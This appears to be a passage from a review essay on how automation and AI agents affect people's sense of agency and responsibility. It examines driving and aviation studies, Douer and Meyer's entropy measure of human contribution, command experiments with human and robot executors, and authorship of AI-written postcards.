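Berberian and colleagues tested how automation affects the sense of agency. There is also direct evidence that automation delays intervention. In an experiment described in Wen and colleagues' review, drivers took longer to brake in an emergency when using cruise control than when controlling the speed themselves. *The Attentional Cost of IT Interference and Delegation* (Tkiouat, 2024) compared two ways of asking drivers to supervise an automated car in a simulator. Some drivers monitored passively for long periods, while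 others monitored for short periods and then took the wheel. Those who only monitored looked at the road less during later monitoring requests and responded more slowly to requests to take over. The groups differed both in how long they monitored and in whether they then drove, so either difference could explain the result.

None of this shows that a weaker sense of agency caused the delay. Wen and colleagues attribute the slow braking to drivers' feet being unprepared and to the time needed to switch tasks, and Tkiouat's explanation is that drivers learned whether to expect to be needed. Reminders to hold the wheel may not help. In another study from the review, drivers held the wheel and looked at the road as instructed, but some still failed to stop the car from hitting an object.

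The evidence that feeling in control improves monitoring comes mainly from laboratory studies of attention, in which people watched objects they controlled more closely than objects they did not. Wen and colleagues infer that drivers who feel agency over a car will monitor it better, but they cite no driving experiment that tests this. Inattention could also reduce the feeling of control, since a driver who has stopped paying attention has less reason to feel that she is controlling the car.

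The closest thing to a test comes from aviation. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with an aircraft supervision task in which participants saw messages about what the system would do next. The messages improved performance and acceptance of the system, and *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports that they also increased the sense of control. But the messages may have improved performance simply by informing people, since an operator who knows the system's next move can supervise it better whether or not she feels more in control.

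Evidence from drivers is mixed. In Tkiouat's survey of 1,665 users of highly automated driving, those with a stronger sense of agency reported using the system less when they were not alert, which suggests that the feeling may encourage caution. But in the simulator study by George and colleagues, slower reactions to the silent failures were associated with higher ratings of control, the reverse of what they had predicted. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels more like control. Drivers gave their ratings after each trial, so the late correction may have raised them. Feeling in control could also have made drivers complacent, but the mode with continuously shared steering produced both higher ratings and faster reactions, which counts against that explanation.

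To test the missing link between feeling in control and catching errors, an experimenter would have to change how much control people feel without changing what they know or how much they do, and then make the automation fail. Random success might do this, since Oishi and colleagues found that luck alone raised ratings of control in their steering task. If lucky participants then caught an autopilot's error sooner than unlucky ones, the feeling of control would be the most likely cause.

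### Why help can raise or lower the sense of agency

Both the steering software and the autopilot took work away from people, but ratings of control rose in some of the steering experiments and fell in the flight simulator. The type of action cannot explain this difference by itself. Steering is continuous, whereas engaging a heading takes one press of a button. Ueda and colleagues recommend keeping operators' hands busy to preserve their sense of agency, even if the machine does not fully use their input. But the assisted drivers in the driving simulator also steered continuously, and their sense of agency fell. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, assistance that made individual decisions less demanding went with better performance and, unlike Berberian and colleagues' autopilot, a stronger sense of agency.

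Whether the help was hidden is a better explanation, though an incomplete one. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, the system began to brake 100 ms after another car cut in and slowed down, while drivers needed about 700 ms to reach the pedal. The experimenters did not tell the 19 drivers about the assistance, and the drivers rated their control over the car's speed as highly with it as without it. These ratings were too high if drivers meant that the car slowed because they braked. By contrast, the autopilot's contribution was obvious, as were the corrections that lowered ratings in the other driving simulator.

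However, steering assistance raised agency ratings even among participants who knew about it. *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction* (Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues, 2023) found that implicit agency in simulated autonomous driving was highest when the system explained both its immediate and its longer-term intentions. Ratings seem to fall when people notice exactly where the machine has replaced their own action. That is hard in the dot task, even for someone who knows about the help, but a participant at level 3 of the autopilot knows that she did not choose the heading.

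The choice of goal cannot explain the contrast, because the experimenters set the goal in both cases and the software pursued the same goal as the participant. Everyone in the flight simulator wanted to avoid the other aircraft, and their ratings still fell. These experiments did not test whether choosing the goal protects the sense of agency. That question matters for the Lisbon booking, where the woman only set the goal.

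Differences between ratings and binding explain some of the disagreement. The two measures diverged in the experiments with Bobby, and binding weakened under substantial help in Coyle and colleagues' pointer task. But these differences don't explain the main conflict, because the steering and autopilot results disagree even when only ratings are compared.

The wording of the ratings probably matters more, as it seems to have in the dot task. Berberian and colleagues asked participants how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, so participants were likely to count the steps they performed rather than judge whether the aircraft went where they wanted.

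The data best support the explanation that people's sense of agency depends on both the result and whether they can see their own contribution to it. Help raises ratings when it improves a result people would struggle to achieve alone and leaves them an action that still seems to matter. It lowers ratings when people can see that the machine has taken over their part. This fits the joystick task, in which modest help raised ratings and total automation lowered them. It also fits a study of a remotely operated construction machine in Wen and colleagues' review. Operators kept a strong sense of agency when the software blended an ideal path with their own movements, but lost much of it when the software steered towards the goal for them.

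The explanation remains tentative because no experiment has varied both factors in the same task. Berberian and colleagues do not report how often participants avoided the other aircraft at each level, so the autopilot may have improved their performance little even as it took over more steps. The braking study also fits the explanation poorly. Drivers noticed that they drove better with assistance and saw no sign that the system had taken over, but their ratings of control stayed the same.

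## Felt responsibility compared with measured contribution in aided decisions

It is harder to tell how much of a decision was a person's own when a machine advises her than when steering software blocks her commands, because the software can log every command it blocks. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, quantified this for people who sorted items with an automated aid. They compared how much a perfectly rational person would contribute, how much participants did contribute, and how much participants thought they had contributed.

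Douer and Meyer call this contribution "causal responsibility" and distinguish it from the duties of a job and from legal and moral responsibility. An operator can therefore have a demanding role and still contribute little to what happens.

### Entropy as a measure of contribution

The measure, introduced in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), uses entropy, the information-theory measure of how hard an outcome is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 97% of the time has about 0.19 bits, because a guess of heads is nearly always right, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. The entropy of a variable X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible outcome.

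Let X be the person's decision and Y the system's recommendation. The person's share is

share = H(X | Y) / H(X),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains, on average, once the recommendation is known. If the recommendation always settles the decision, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the person decides without any regard to the recommendation, all of it remains and the share is 1, or 100%.

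Here is an example that is not Douer and Meyer's. A system picks one of two options equally often, and a person independently reverses 3% of its picks. Each option still wins half the time, so the outcome carries 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knows the system's pick can predict the outcome with 97% confidence, which leaves

−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 0.19 bits.

The person's share is therefore about 19%. A person who never reverses a pick has a share of 0. The share differs from the percentage of picks reversed and climbs quickly. Reversing 11% of picks would give a share of 50%.

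Douer and Meyer predict the share by working out how a rational person would weigh her own evidence against the system's. Their main example is a weapon that classifies targets for a human operator. If the operator and the designers have the same priorities, her share falls as the system gets better at telling targets from other objects. It drops below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is. Her share is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it, because she has the same information and the same choice in both cases. The calculation ignores time, which would matter if she had only two seconds to object. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a "human in the loop" does not guarantee that the human contributes anything meaningful.

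### What people contributed and what they thought they contributed

In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and they accepted it or rejected it as defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A small red or green square showed how the aid had classified the item. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They learned after every decision whether they had been right.

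The weaker aid classified 69% of items correctly and the better one 87%. Douer and Meyer also controlled how well the students could judge on their own by changing how much the heights overlapped. Working alone, half the students could do about as well as the weaker aid, and the other half about as well as the better one. Every student made 100 decisions with each aid, and the first 50 were practice.

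The second experiment had 30 students, all poor at judging the items without help, and two aids that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One aid weighed errors the same way the students' scoring did. The other was overcautious, catching 99.6% of defective items but also flagging 65% of good ones.

After using each aid, students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had used its indications, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. Their felt contribution is the average of the three ratings, with the first two reversed.

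| Experiment | Student's own judgement | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Poor | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Good | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Good | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Poor | Better | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Poor | Better but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares, and 0.94 between the measured share and felt contribution. The averages in the table also give a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted share and felt contribution. Each correlation rests on only six averages, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The correlations show that felt contribution rose and fell with the measured share across conditions, but not that any individual student knew how much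 she had contributed.

The experiments also cannot show whether the ratings were too high or too low overall, since 2.5 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any percentage. The three statements behind those ratings are about reliance and do not mention control or responsibility. Students also rated a separate statement, that a human using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with poor judgement rated it 4.3 for the better aid, although they rated their own contribution at 2.5. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but people may well hold someone responsible for a decision she did little to shape.

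The students' ratings followed their influence more closely than ratings did in some of the steering experiments. One likely reason is that students could see each time whether they had gone along with the aid's verdict.

Students with poor judgement contributed far too much when they had the better aid. They should have followed it almost always, which would have made their share 12%, but their measured shares were 46% and 43%. As a result, their final decisions separated good items from defective ones less well than the aid would have done alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. Yet these students also reported the smallest contributions of all. They did contribute less than the others, but they still overruled the aid too often.

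Students' felt contribution seems to have depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had actually done. In Douer and Meyer's statistical models, the perceived quality of the aid accounted for half of the indirect link between the conditions and felt contribution in the first experiment, and three quarters in the second. This fits the inference account of agency. But students rated the aid and their own contribution on the same questionnaire, so one answer may have influenced the other.

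### People who only watch

Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated two of these conditions with 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair, who could judge the items only poorly, did the task while the other watched from behind. The measured share again exceeded the predicted share, at 49% compared with 12% for the better aid and 81% compared with 69% for the weaker one.

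The students doing the task rated their contribution at 4.5 with the weaker aid and 2.5 with the better one. The observers' ratings were closer together, at 4.2 and 3.1, even though they had seen every item, verdict and decision. At the end, both groups were asked which aid the person doing the task had relied on more. The students doing the task emphatically named the better one, while the observers thought the difference was slight. Onlookers may therefore underestimate how much a good machine is doing. All of this evidence comes from one laboratory and a simple task, so it is uncertain how far it applies to experienced operators.

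Ratings of responsibility also fall when people only read about a capable machine. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, ratings of the human's responsibility averaged 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had little involvement and 3.87 when it had a lot. Ratings of control fell from 5.07 to 3.32. However, the scenarios described how much authority the human had, and nobody made a decision in which their actual contribution could be measured.

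### Random reversals and careful agreement

The formula depends only on how predictable a person's decisions are from the system's picks, not on her reasons. If the person in the 3% example rolled dice to choose which picks to reverse, her share would still be 19%. If she ignored the system and tossed a coin every time, it would be 100%. If she reversed every pick, it would be 0%, because anyone who knew the system's pick could predict the outcome perfectly.

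Douer and Meyer's predicted share avoids the first problem by assuming a rational person, who departs from the advice only when her own evidence justifies it. Their measured share still has this problem, and some of the students' excess contribution consisted of bad decisions. A random reversal does change the outcome, so it is reasonable to count it as a causal contribution, though not as a sign of good judgement.

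The more serious objection for human oversight is that a person who carefully checks every recommendation and finds each one correct scores 0, the same as a person who approves them all without looking. The formula also ignores the stakes. If a system picks each option equally often and makes one disastrous error in a thousand decisions, a supervisor who catches every such error and changes nothing else has a share of about 1%. A low share therefore cannot show that a supervisor is useless, and neither can the fact that someone approves nearly everything an AI agent proposes.

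Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alert at an Israeli dairy that signals to the control room that a milk tank is empty and needs flushing with detergent. A faulty sensor occasionally triggers the alert while the tank still holds milk, but 99.975% of alerts are correct. A mistaken flush costs 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless trip to look inside the tank costs 750. Even an operator who suspects a false alarm therefore does better on average by flushing. An operator who always flushes has a measured contribution of 0, even if flushing is a reasoned choice.

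The researchers then told five people at the dairy about an incident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control room operator among them thought the operator in the incident bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor and two managers held him fully responsible, and a production worker largely agreed. Douer and colleagues see a risk that people will wrongly blame operators who were right to trust a reliable system, making them moral crumple zones (people blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it).

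But this operator did have control in an important sense, because the tank would not have been flushed unless he pressed the button. He could have looked inside it first or called the shift supervisor, who had filled it half an hour earlier. If he knew when it had been filled, he had more reason to doubt this alert than the average one, since a full tank normally lasts about four hours. His share is 0 because a rational operator would always comply, even though he could have acted differently.

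### Judging a single decision

Douer and Meyer accept that an average over many decisions cannot determine what someone contributed to one of them. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), they propose two measures for single events. These measures partly address the objections above, though Douer and Meyer do not present them as replies.

The first measure compares three estimates of how likely an event is: one from the system's information alone, one from the person's own information alone, and one from both combined. The person's share is

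share = D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, own)],

where D is a standard distance between probability estimates. The closer the combined estimate lies to her own, the larger her share. In their example, a warning system's alert implies a 72% chance that something is wrong, but what the person has observed implies only 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, and her share is 79%.

The second measure rates how reasonable her action was by comparing its expected benefit with that of the best available action. If the person in the example dismisses the warning and something turns out to be wrong, her decision still gets the top score of 1, because dismissing it was the best choice on the evidence she had.

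A person whose own evidence leads to the same estimate as the system's now has a share of 0.5 instead of 0, so careful agreement earns some credit. A reversal against strong evidence scores close to 0 for reasonableness. However, the first measure assumes that the person combined the evidence perfectly, because an investigator cannot observe her reasoning. If the investigator knows only what was on the screen, someone who studied it and someone who clicked straight through will get the same score.

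*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) assigns blame by comparing an action with an alternative in a causal model, which would account for the dairy operator's option to look inside the tank. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) divides the information that a human and an AI have about an outcome into what only the human provides, what only the AI provides, what they share, and what emerges only when they are combined. Careful agreement belongs to the shared part, which Douer and Meyer's original formula does not credit to the person. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer extend Douer and Meyer's approach to decisions whose conditions change over time, which the original model cannot handle directly because it assumes stable behaviour.

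In Douer and Meyer's experiments, people decide after a machine has advised them, whereas in delegation the person acts first. The woman who asked an AI agent to book her trip to Lisbon had no say after the agent made its choice, so knowing that choice leaves no uncertainty about the booking. The original formula would therefore count her influence through the agent as the agent's and give her a share of 0, even though a request for Porto would have produced a different trip.

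A measure designed for AI-assisted writing suits her case better. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines a person's contribution as the fraction of the information in the AI's output that is shared with the person's input. For the booking, her share would include the city, the month and the price limit, but not the riverside hotel or the breakfast.

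## Giving orders to a person, a robot or a computer

Psychologists have studied simpler versions of the Lisbon booking to find out whether people who order an action feel that they did it themselves when another person or a machine carries it out. The results have depended heavily on whether researchers asked people directly or inferred their feelings from time estimates.

### Hearing an order and giving one

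The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004), tested whether people could feel in control of another person's arms. Each participant, a student, stood in front of a mirror with their arms hidden under a smock. A second student stood behind and reached forward through the sleeves, so that this helper's gloved hands appeared where the participant's would have been. The helper followed 26 recorded instructions, such as to wave hello with the right hand. Sixteen participants heard the instructions too, and seventeen heard nothing. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the arms and how far they had consciously willed the movements. The two ratings averaged 3.00 for those who heard the instructions and 2.05 for those who did not.

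Participants controlled nothing, so the accurate rating was 1. Hearing the instructions therefore produced a mild illusion of control, with the average rating still below the middle of the scale. Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. Students who heard the wrong instructions gave ratings of 1.77, about the same as students who heard nothing (1.74) and lower than students who heard the right ones (2.46). Ratings were 2.55 when students heard the right instruction three seconds early, but 1.71 when they heard it three seconds late. These results fit the inference account's requirements of priority and consistency.

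Wegner and colleagues also looked for a physical sign of the effect. The helper snapped a rubber band against one wrist before and after the series of movements, while electrodes measured how much the participant's skin reacted. By the second snap, the reaction had faded except in participants who had heard the right instructions. But the size of the reaction was not significantly related to how much control participants reported, so it may have reflected sympathy with the arms more than a feeling of moving them.

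None of these participants gave the instructions. Someone who gives an order also thinks of the action before it happens, and she does something to cause it. But she can see that somebody else is performing it, which should weaken her sense of agency according to the inference account.

In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014) tested people in this position using intentional binding, which treats shorter time estimates as a sign of agency. The 28 participants worked in pairs. The leader pressed a key whenever she liked, and a tone sounded 100 to 600 ms later. The follower had to press another key as soon as he heard the tone. On each trial, one of them estimated either the gap between the leader's press and the tone or the gap between the tone and the follower's press. Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for both gaps. Pfister and colleagues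 concluded that the leaders' feeling of agency extended to the action they had prompted.

In a second experiment, which analysed data from 23 people, the follower's press triggered its own tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates for the first two gaps, but leaders and followers did not differ in their estimates of the gap between the follower's press and the final tone. Leaders thus seemed to feel agency over the follower's response but not over what it caused.

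The evidence for this boundary is weak. The difference between leaders and followers did not vary significantly across the three gaps (p = .094). Pfister and colleagues compared leaders' estimates with followers', so the difference may have arisen because followers, who were busy reacting, overestimated a gap that leaders judged normally. Pfister and colleagues also point out that the final tone came late, after several other events, and that leaders knew the follower had caused it. Leaders were also hardly giving orders, since they decided only when the sequence would start.

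### Ordering an electric shock

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) gave the person in charge a real decision. The study recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, executor and victim. The executor pressed one of two keys. One sent a painful electric shock to the victim's hand and earned five euro cents, and the other did neither. In one condition, the executor chose the key while the commander only watched. In the other, the commander stood beside the executor and told her on each of 60 trials whether to give a shock. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 ms after each key press, and the commander and executor each estimated the delay. At the end, all participants rated how responsible they had felt in each role.

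| Role | Who decided | Average estimate of the gap | Responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Executor | 437 ms | 89% |
| Executor | Commander | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander | Executor | 475 ms | – |
| Commander | Commander | 477 ms | 81.5% |

Executors who obeyed orders judged the gap to be 50 ms longer than those who chose for themselves did, and they felt less than half as responsible. Commanders gave nearly identical estimates when they issued orders and when they watched, and a Bayesian analysis favoured there being no difference. Their estimates should have been shorter when they issued orders if the sense of agency had passed to them. Caspar and colleagues call this result "socially pessimistic" because neither the person giving an order nor the person obeying it seems to feel agency over the harm. They suspect that commanders reported high responsibility because the commanders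 knew they ought to feel it.

The commanders' ratings were well founded, whatever the motive behind them, because executors had to obey and the commander alone decided whether the victim received a shock. If commanders lacked a feeling of agency, that would be a false negative. But the time estimates are weak evidence of one, because commanders gave their orders aloud and judged a gap that began with someone else's key press. Their estimates of that gap might not reflect a feeling of agency over their own spoken order.

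A second experiment, with data from 31 women, addressed part of this problem. Commanders now pressed a key themselves to display an order on the executor's screen, and estimated the time between their key press and the tone. In one condition, the executor had to follow the order. In another, the computer ignored the commander's choice and displayed a random order. In the third, the executor could disobey. Commanders' time estimates did not differ significantly between conditions. Caspar and colleagues conclude that choosing an outcome does not produce a full sense of agency when somebody else carries out the action.

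Commanders pressed a key and then heard a tone in all three conditions, so equally strong binding in each would have produced the same results. The experiment had no condition in which commanders gave the shock themselves after a similar delay, so it cannot show that delegation weakened binding. The delay between the commander's keypress and the tone also included the executor's response time, which made it longer and more variable than the executor's own delay. Caspar and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because other researchers have found binding at delays of up to four seconds.

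The responsibility ratings varied much more. Commanders rated their responsibility at 90% on average when the executor had to obey, 64% when the computer replaced their choice with a random order, and 42% when the executor could disobey. These ratings did not simply follow how much influence commanders had. In the random condition, the commander's choice of key did not affect whether the victim received a shock, yet commanders rated themselves more responsible there than when executors could disobey. Executors who could disobey still followed about two thirds of orders, so commanders probably had some influence over them. The likely reason for the lower ratings is that a person who decides freely takes on a share of the responsibility, whereas a random process does not.

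It remains unclear whether giving orders makes people harsher. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free executors (31.6 versus 29.2 out of 60), but in the second they chose fewer (31.3 versus 36.3). Caspar and colleagues suggest that free executors gave more shocks in the second experiment because victims could no longer tell who had made the decision.

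### When a robot carries out the order

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants sat in a separate room and watched live video of the victim's hand and the executor's buttons. They pressed a key to order a shock or no shock, and the executor pressed the matching button. The executor was a person in one condition and a robot that looked nothing like a person in another. In a third condition, participants passed on the experimenter's orders to a human executor.

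One study in the paper recorded both time estimates and responsibility ratings. Of its 48 participants, 28 gave usable estimates of the time between their own key press and the tone that followed the executor's key press. These estimates did not differ between the three conditions. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that this result cannot show whether participants' sense of agency was equally strong or equally weak, because they never delivered the shock themselves.

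Participants rated their responsibility at 86.2% when they commanded the robot, 75.6% when they commanded a person and 55.8% when they passed on an order. The researchers had told them that the executor would always obey, so they had the same control over the robot as over the person. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the robot and person ratings differ by about ten points because people can shift some responsibility onto another human but not onto a simple machine. This would also explain why commanders in the 2018 study gave their lowest ratings when another person could decide.

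The difference between human and robot executors is less certain than that between deciding and passing on an order. In a brain-scanning study in the same paper, with the same three conditions, people rated their responsibility at 82% with the robot executor and 81% with the human one. The rating for passing on an order was again much lower, at 56.2%.

People who felt more responsible also ordered fewer shocks, with a correlation of −0.39. This could mean that a sense of responsibility restrains people who delegate, but people who have ordered few shocks may also find it easier to say they were responsible for them.

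None of these experiments gave the machine anything to decide. The robot only pressed the button it was told to press, whereas an AI agent makes choices of its own. If people share responsibility only with executors that seem to make decisions, they may shift more of it onto an AI agent than participants shifted onto the robot.

### Instructing a computer

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, come closer to that case, because in half of their trials the computer chose what to do. They adapted Pfister and colleagues' experiment for online participants and put a computer in the follower's place. When participants gave a specific command, they told the computer which direction to move something on the screen. When they gave a general command, they told it only to go ahead, and it picked a direction at random.

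The researchers analysed data from 35 of the 36 participants in the first study. Participants pressed one of the four arrow keys to give a specific command, or the space bar to give a general one. A beep sounded 200 to 700 ms later. After another 300 to 700 ms, a synthetic voice announced a direction, and 200 to 700 ms after that a square moved that way. On each trial, participants estimated one of these three gaps, which the researchers had named in advance. Each participant made 20 estimates of each gap for each type of command.

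The researchers analysed data from 47 of the 50 participants in the second study. They removed the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. To give participants a reason to care about the result, they turned the square into a ghost-like game character that moved left or right to win or lose 10 points. Participants chose the winning direction 99% of the time when they gave specific commands, but winning was a matter of luck when the commands were general.

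| Study | Gap | Estimates compared with the study's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key press to beep | Shorter |
| 1 | Beep to computer's voice | No significant difference |
| 1 | Computer's voice to movement | Longer |
| 2 | Key press to computer's voice | Shorter, by 42 ms |
| 2 | Computer's voice to movement | No significant difference (31 ms longer, p = .059) |

Didion and colleagues treat shorter estimates as intentional binding. They conclude that people in the second study felt agency over the computer's spoken response but not over the character's movement. Whether the command was specific or general made no significant difference in either study.

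Participants in the second study also judged their own agency. After a run of 18 trials, they rated from 0 to 4 how much they felt they had caused the character to move in the last round. Ratings were mostly high after specific commands, but mostly low after general commands whether participants had won or lost points. Participants therefore judged themselves to be the cause when they had chosen the direction, although their time estimates did not indicate a stronger feeling of agency.

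Didion and colleagues argue that if people's immediate feelings do not extend to the results of their instructions, designers cannot rely on those feelings to make users take responsibility. They suggest adding "friction", meaning small obstacles that make people stop and think about what they are asking for.

### How much the two studies establish

The ratings are the more informative result, and they were accurate. The computer always carried out specific commands, so the participant's choice determined where the character went. After general commands, a random process determined the direction. Participants took credit for the direction only when they had chosen it, so the study provides no evidence of an illusion of control. If anything, some of the low ratings were too low, because the question was whether participants had caused the character to move, and in both conditions it moved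 only if they pressed a key.

Winning points also did not lead people to claim a movement they had not chosen. In the steering experiment by Oishi and colleagues, a lucky success raised people's ratings of control, but those participants had been steering throughout and could not tell how much they had contributed to the outcome. In Didion and colleagues' game, people who pressed the space bar knew they had not picked a direction. A brief five-point rating might still have missed a small effect of luck.

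This weakens the case for friction, because participants judged their part correctly with no encouragement beyond being asked. A prompt to reflect might help people who would otherwise never consider the question, but neither study compared systems with and without such prompts.

The claim that people did not feel agency over the outcome rests entirely on the last gap, which began with the computer's voice, not the participant's key press. A participant could have felt a strong connection between her press and the character's movement without perceiving the voice and the movement as closer together. To test for that connection, the researchers would have had to ask about the whole gap from press to movement and compare it with a version in which the key moved the character directly after the same delay.

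The way Didion and colleagues calculated binding also makes it unclear whether people compressed or stretched a gap. People tend to underestimate long gaps more than short ones, so the researchers subtracted the part of each error that the gap's length predicted and analysed the remainder. This method makes the remainders average about zero across the whole study. Suppose that participants underestimated the first gap by 100 ms and the second by 30 ms, and that the gaps were equally long and equally common. Subtracting the average error of −65 ms would give −35 ms for the first gap and +35 ms for the second, so people would seem to have stretched the second gap even though they had compressed it. The measured values of −42 and +31 ms therefore show that people compressed the first gap more than the second, but people may have compressed both.

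With p = .059, the average did not differ from zero clearly enough to pass the usual threshold of .05, which does not prove that there was no effect. But the average leaned towards longer estimates, the opposite of binding, so the study gives no hint of a hidden feeling of agency.

The remaining finding is a reliable difference between the two gaps, which nearly any account of binding would predict. The first gap began with a voluntary movement that the participant could feel and time for herself, while the second began with a spoken word, which lasts longer than a key press and has a less definite start. Participants also used their own computers at home. The researchers asked them not to use Bluetooth headphones, which can delay sound, but could not check whether they complied.

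No AI model took part in either study. The computer repeated the direction it received or picked one at random, and the exchange took about a second. Didion and colleagues say that they cannot prove the results apply to personal agents or other systems with greater consequences.

If the pattern in the ratings did carry over, the woman with the Lisbon booking would claim only the details she had specified, and she would be right. But a real booking allows a kind of confusion that the experiment's general commands did not. Participants chose the direction entirely or not at all, and half of the computer's random choices could be expected to lose them points. An AI agent fills in details to suit the person who asked, so that person can much more easily mistake its choices for their own. Participants also weren't asked for a single verdict on a result that mixed their choices with the computer's,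 which is what the woman gave when she told her friend that she had booked the trip.

### When a computer presses the button

Didion and colleagues found no binding between a computer's action and its effect, but Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026) did, in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*. They built a "ghost button" that sank by itself when a computer sent it a signal. A tone followed 250 ms later, and participants timed it with a clock hand, as in the original binding experiment. In other blocks, the tone came without any button press.

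The 41 participants in the analysis placed the tone 101.5 ms too early when it followed the ghost button and 13.5 ms too early when it came alone. This 88 ms difference was close to the 105 ms that Roselli and colleagues found in a separate group of 35 people who pressed a button themselves. The researchers interpret the ghost-button result as vicarious agency towards a computer.

They also describe an earlier experiment in which the physical step seemed to matter. Observers showed binding when a small robot pressed a key to produce a tone, but not when the same robot sent the command over Bluetooth. In Didion and colleagues' studies, the computer's action was a spoken word, and no object moved until the outcome, which may be one reason for the different results. The ghost button's tone also came after the same delay every time, whereas the delay in the other experiment varied. Roselli and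 colleagues compared the tone with one that had no cause, which is a clearer baseline than a study's average error.

Predictability could explain the ghost-button result without any sense of agency. The sinking button signalled that a tone would follow in a quarter of a second, while the tone in the other blocks came without warning. Roselli and colleagues tried to rule out a learned association by changing the tone's pitch on 30% of trials, which made no difference to binding. But the timing, which is what binding measures, stayed just as predictable. In their favour, they cite other experiments in which people perceived two outside events as further apart even when one caused the other. Brain recordings suggest a difference between the two groups. An early response to the tone was weaker when people had pressed the button themselves, as usually happens with sounds people make, but it was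 not significantly weaker with the ghost button.

Participants in the ghost-button experiment gave no order and had no control over the tone. If binding reflects a feeling of agency, their feeling was wholly mistaken, but if it reflects predictability or a perceived cause, they may have had no such feeling. Only their own reports could help decide between these readings, and Roselli and colleagues did not collect any. They thought it would be strange to ask people how much control they had felt over somebody else's action, and knew of no research on vicarious agency that had used such ratings. Wegner and colleagues had asked almost exactly that question about the arms in the mirror, and their participants gave low ratings that rose when they knew in advance what the arms would do.

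## Who feels like the author of AI-written text, and who the law says is

In Didion and colleagues' game, people took credit for a character's movement only when they had chosen its direction. Credit for text written with AI is harder to divide, because the writer and the software can both contribute to the same sentence. Text also usually carries someone's name, so the writer has to decide what to tell readers about who wrote it, as well as what she believes.

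### The AI ghostwriter effect

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) began this line of research with two experiments on postcards. In July 2022, 30 people each produced four postcards about an imaginary visit to New York and posted them on a blog-style website. They wrote one alone. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the other three, and participants had a different amount of influence over each. They rated from 1 to 7 how well various descriptions fitted each way of writing. The table gives the median ratings for two of these descriptions.

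| Way of writing | What the participant did | The AI was a ghostwriter | The AI was writing and I was assisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Wrote 100–200 words without AI | 2.5 | 1 |
| Editing | Changed up to 30 words of a finished postcard | 5 | 5.5 |
| Choosing | Picked one of three finished postcards | 6 | 5 |
| Getting | Took the only postcard on offer | 6.5 | 4 |

Participants also rated who each text should belong to and who had controlled its content, on a line from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). They placed all three AI-written postcards significantly closer to the AI than the one they had written themselves. Ownership ratings did not differ significantly between editing, choosing and getting, but people felt more in control when they could edit. They did not feel detectably more in control when choosing from three postcards than when receiving one, which fits Klusowski and colleagues'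 finding that choice alone seldom creates an illusion of control.

These ratings were roughly accurate. People who were given a postcard without editing it contributed nothing to its wording. The text already existed when they clicked "generate", and the website waited three seconds before showing it. Editing gave participants some influence over the text, and their ratings of control reflected this better than their ratings of ownership did. The wording of the ownership question, "To whom should this text belong?", may explain the difference, because it is about who is entitled to the text, which need not depend on who shaped it. With 30 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in ownership.

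When participants posted the AI-written postcards, they could type anything in the author field. For each way of writing, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI. Most gave their own names, although they mostly thought the text should belong to the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. It was equally strong whether the researchers had trained the model on the participant's own writing or only said they had.

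### Feeling like an author and claiming to be one

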